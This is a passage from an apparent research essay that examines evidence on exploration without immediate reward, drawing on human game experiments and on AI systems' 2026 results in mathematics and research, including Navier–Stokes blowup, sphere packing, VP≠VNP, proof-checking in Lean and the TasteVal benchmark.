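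Players of the scrambled game may still have wanted useful elements but been unable to recognise them. In either case, the knowledge of which elements were promising came from outside the game. A player who has never seen the combination can guess that a human will lead to more things than an alien, because humans make things in the real world. The objection to the evidence from language models, that someone had already done much of the exploration, also applies here.

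These experiments cannot show whether the preference comes from evolution, schooling, other games or a lifetime of finding versatile things useful. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* found that children playing Little Alchemy relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the gap narrowed with age. The researchers did not attribute the gap to what children know about the elements, which suggests that the strategy also develops.

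People can also give up immediate reward when the objects mean nothing to them, if they know the odds of success. In *A Rational Model of Innovation by Recombination*, Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths gave 210 people ten actions per round. Participants could use each action to collect points from an item or to try to fuse two items into a more valuable one. Trying to fuse items earned no immediate points. Participants were told how often fusions succeed and how much more the new items are worth.

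Suppose a basic item is worth 1 point, one fusion in five succeeds, and each success triples the value of the best item. Collecting points ten times earns 10. Each fusion attempt multiplies the expected value of the best item by 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so seven attempts followed by three collections earn about 3 × 1.4^7, or 32. In most rounds, participants fused first and then switched once to collecting. They fused more when success was more likely or the gains were larger, but low odds discouraged them more than they should have. Many tried fusing even when the best plan was never to fuse.

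This is the clearest evidence here that people will give up immediate points for a later benefit, because they could have collected points at every step. But participants knew from the instructions that fusion could earn them more points, and how many more. Every successful fusion also produced an item worth more than the ones before it. A test of whether people will pursue a benefit that comes only after several steps would need early fusions that produce items worth no more than the basic ones, and instructions that don't mention that a later fusion would be valuable.

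## What AI's recent mathematics and research work shows

In a long mathematical proof, a lemma may help only in combination with two others that nobody has found yet, so it brings the theorem no closer when it first appears. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems proved many theorems with long proofs in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on November 20 with internal Claude models. Nobody ran the same systems without the human literature or without the intermediate results they used, so these results have no control group. But published accounts of a few proofs describe what guided the search.

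### From easier fluid problems to Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, called blowup. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Mathematicians had already proved blowup in easier cases. Some removed the fluid's viscosity, or internal friction, which turns the Navier–Stokes equations into the Euler equations. Others added walls or allowed an irregular force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describe these steps:

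| Date | Who proved blowup | What made the problem easier |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Hou and Luo | No viscosity, and the fluid is in a cylinder |
| 2023 | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | No viscosity, and the force may be irregular |
| August 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with AI | No viscosity |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | No viscosity (but also no outside force) |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents | Nothing, as this is the prize problem |

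The central idea came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a solution without blowup, and combined them into a solution that does blow up. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not. According to Quanta Magazine, the remaining step was to build such a sequence with a smooth combined force, and both AI-assisted teams appear to have done so.

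OpenAI first gave groups of agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force in about 50 hours. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the coding tool Codex to collect each group's most useful insights, and put these into new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

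The Euler result was valuable whether or not it helped with Navier–Stokes. The insights Codex collected are more relevant to staged learning, because they came from unfinished work. A person or model had to judge which ones were worth keeping before any proof existed. OpenAI does not report how often those judgements were right, or how well the agents would have done without shared insights.

The origin of the agents' approach is disputed. According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about his progress with Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see that work before its release, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Either way, both teams built on the layers that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had introduced.

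### A failed approach to sphere packing

OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together* gives a more detailed account of ten results that the company announced in August. A model used the original chains of thought and the finished papers to reconstruct how each proof developed. The reconstruction may be tidier than the search itself, but it includes failed approaches.

One of the ten results concerns how densely equal balls can fill a space with d dimensions. A standard method starts with a function that meets certain conditions and derives an upper limit on the density from it. The open question was how low a limit this method can give when d is large. The model turned this into the question of how small a ball can contain the negative part of a related function.

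The model's first approach used standard inequalities to show that the radius must be at least about 0.282√d. The true value is 0.318√d. Reaching it the same way would have required a stronger inequality, and the model found examples that made this inequality unusable. The approach measured the overall size of the function but not where its negative part was. The model then switched to the Mellin transform, an existing tool that tracks this location, and proved the bound of 0.318√d.

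The model still had to construct a function that reached this bound. A bell curve had the right symmetry but gave a radius of about 0.399√d. The model found a change that would reduce the radius to exactly 0.318√d, saw that the resulting function did not shrink fast enough at large distances, and corrected it.

Each of these attempts produced a number, so the model could tell how close it was. The first half of the proof also set the target for the second. Progress on other problems in 2026 could be measured in a similar way. The best known exponent for multiplying large matrices fell from 2.37117 in August to 2.25 in October, and OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is optimal, as Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) recounts.

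An improved numerical bound does not always bring a proof of the main theorem closer, though. In August, a Claude model tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but it raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself.

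### Old tools and new concepts

Some proofs did introduce a new intermediate concept. One concerns the number of colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Since 2018, mathematicians had known that the answer was 5, 6 or 7. The proof that four colours are not enough used a network of 1,581 points, so a natural next step was to search for a larger network. OpenAI's model instead ruled out five colours in two steps:

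1. If any colouring with five colours exists, then a "weak measurable" one exists too.
2. No weak measurable colouring with five colours exists.

Neither step rules out five colours by itself, so this is a small example of a payoff that needs both steps. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, explains that mathematicians had already studied measurable colourings, in which, roughly, each colour covers a region with a well-defined area. The new part was using the weak version to reach a conclusion about all colourings. The second step also resembles a known theorem that measurable colourings need at least five colours, so a mathematician could have seen it as progress before anyone had taken the first step.

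The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November combined older ideas. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that computing the permanent of an n × n table of numbers takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in n. The permanent is the sum of the products from every possible way of choosing one number from each row and column. The determinant is the same sum with some of the signs reversed, and computers can calculate it quickly.

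In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum to split the problem into two cases. The proof settles one case with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization, which Aaronson (2026) calls "the oldest trick in the book" in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Aaronson finds OpenAI's proof similar. Neither proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research program that had targeted a closely related question. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur considers the advance far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. Familiar components can therefore combine into a method that specialists did not have, but these descriptions of the finished proof do not show how many combinations the models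 tried.

It is often hard to tell how much of an AI's idea is new. The Decoder quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who wrote that AI-generated proofs frequently use strategies from the literature without citing them, and that the AI usually starts by finding and reading all the related papers. But Aaronson quotes three researchers who credit GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas for a faster way to find minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the smallest total weight. Finding a faster method had been an open problem for decades.

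New results can also build on one another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof that settles whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new theorems from the same OpenAI release, so there are at least two levels of new results, although each supporting theorem has its own paper and is of interest on its own.

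P versus NP may be a harder test, because more of the necessary concepts seem to be missing. It is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that neither people nor AI will find a proof in his lifetime, because there are no good approaches and "too much to do on the way". A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months or days, and that people have solved other problems that once looked hopeless. Fortnow has underestimated AI before. He admits in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs within five years.

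### How often the attempts succeeded

Individual successes are weak evidence of how hard the search was unless the failures are known too. For the October release, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems, and the model solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 count as fully solved, which is about 6% of all the problems. Another 27% of the 372 are solutions to special cases. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, so most of these proofs needed far fewer than the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes.

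OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It released its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs. It called the ten August results a "selection", and Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had tried at similar expense. The success rate is clearer for a set of ten problems in February, because OpenAI published its attempts at all ten and believed that at least five were probably correct.

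djbinder's December analysis ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

The analysis also examines whether AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples, which a program can sometimes do by generating many candidates and testing each one, without building up a chain of lemmas. AI does not appear to rely on counterexamples more than people do. Among the top 300 problems, they made up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, the share was 21%. Whether a result is a counterexample is only a rough guide to the length of the reasoning, since the Navier–Stokes blowup is itself a counterexample to the idea that fluids always stay smooth.

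### A correct step may still be useless

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Checking prevents errors from building up. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without checks, the whole proof is right only 13% of the time. If the model can check each step and retry the wrong ones, it needs about 202 attempts in total to get all 200 steps right.

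Checks also matter in practice. In February, OpenAI first believed its attempt at one of the ten problems was correct, but later concluded it was wrong. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others after the October release, and that 42% of the solved problems had a complete Lean proof.

But Lean's check doesn't show whether a correct lemma will be useful. If the four concepts in the first section's example were lemmas, every candidate could pass, leaving the same 100 million combinations to search. In the Navier–Stokes work, the agents found the proof before another model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, so the formal check confirmed the result but did not guide the search.

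Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way. This is strong evidence that a model can carry out a very long chain of steps. However, Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, and mathematicians had been working on ways to formalize it, so Claude did not have to discover which major ideas were worth developing.

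### Choosing experiments and problems

Research outside mathematics usually has no proof checker, so a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designs the experiments and draws conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent runs them. *TasteVal* compares the model with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

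This is direct evidence that a model can explore well, since choosing experiments is a form of exploration. But an experiment returns a measurement even when the idea behind it fails, so the model can learn something at each step. The benchmark does not isolate cases where several ideas must be in place before any measurement improves. AI research also has a large published literature, from which a model can learn which experiments tend to be informative.

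Interactive games with hidden rules, such as those in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, make prior knowledge less useful because the player has to work out the rules by acting. These games could test staged learning if the player had to discover and combine several rules before making any visible progress. If a game instead marks progress after each new rule, a high score would be evidence of good exploration but not of learning through a long period without reward.

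Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the mathematics results are a poor guide to fields where nobody can quickly confirm even a finished answer. *TasteVal* suggests that the gap varies, because the best model outperformed the experts on its open-ended tasks. However, unlike many open-ended problems, those tasks produce experimental results that a model can compare.

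People also chose most of the mathematical problems. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that good open problems could become scarce, even though anyone can generate unlimited new ones. Tao (2026) argues that most of these lead to no further insight, or are too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach anybody much. The teacher model in SOAR faced a smaller version of this difficulty when it had to write practice problems that would help a student. It could check whether they helped by testing the student on hard problems that people had already selected, but a system choosing new directions for mathematics might not learn for years whether a problem had been worth solving.
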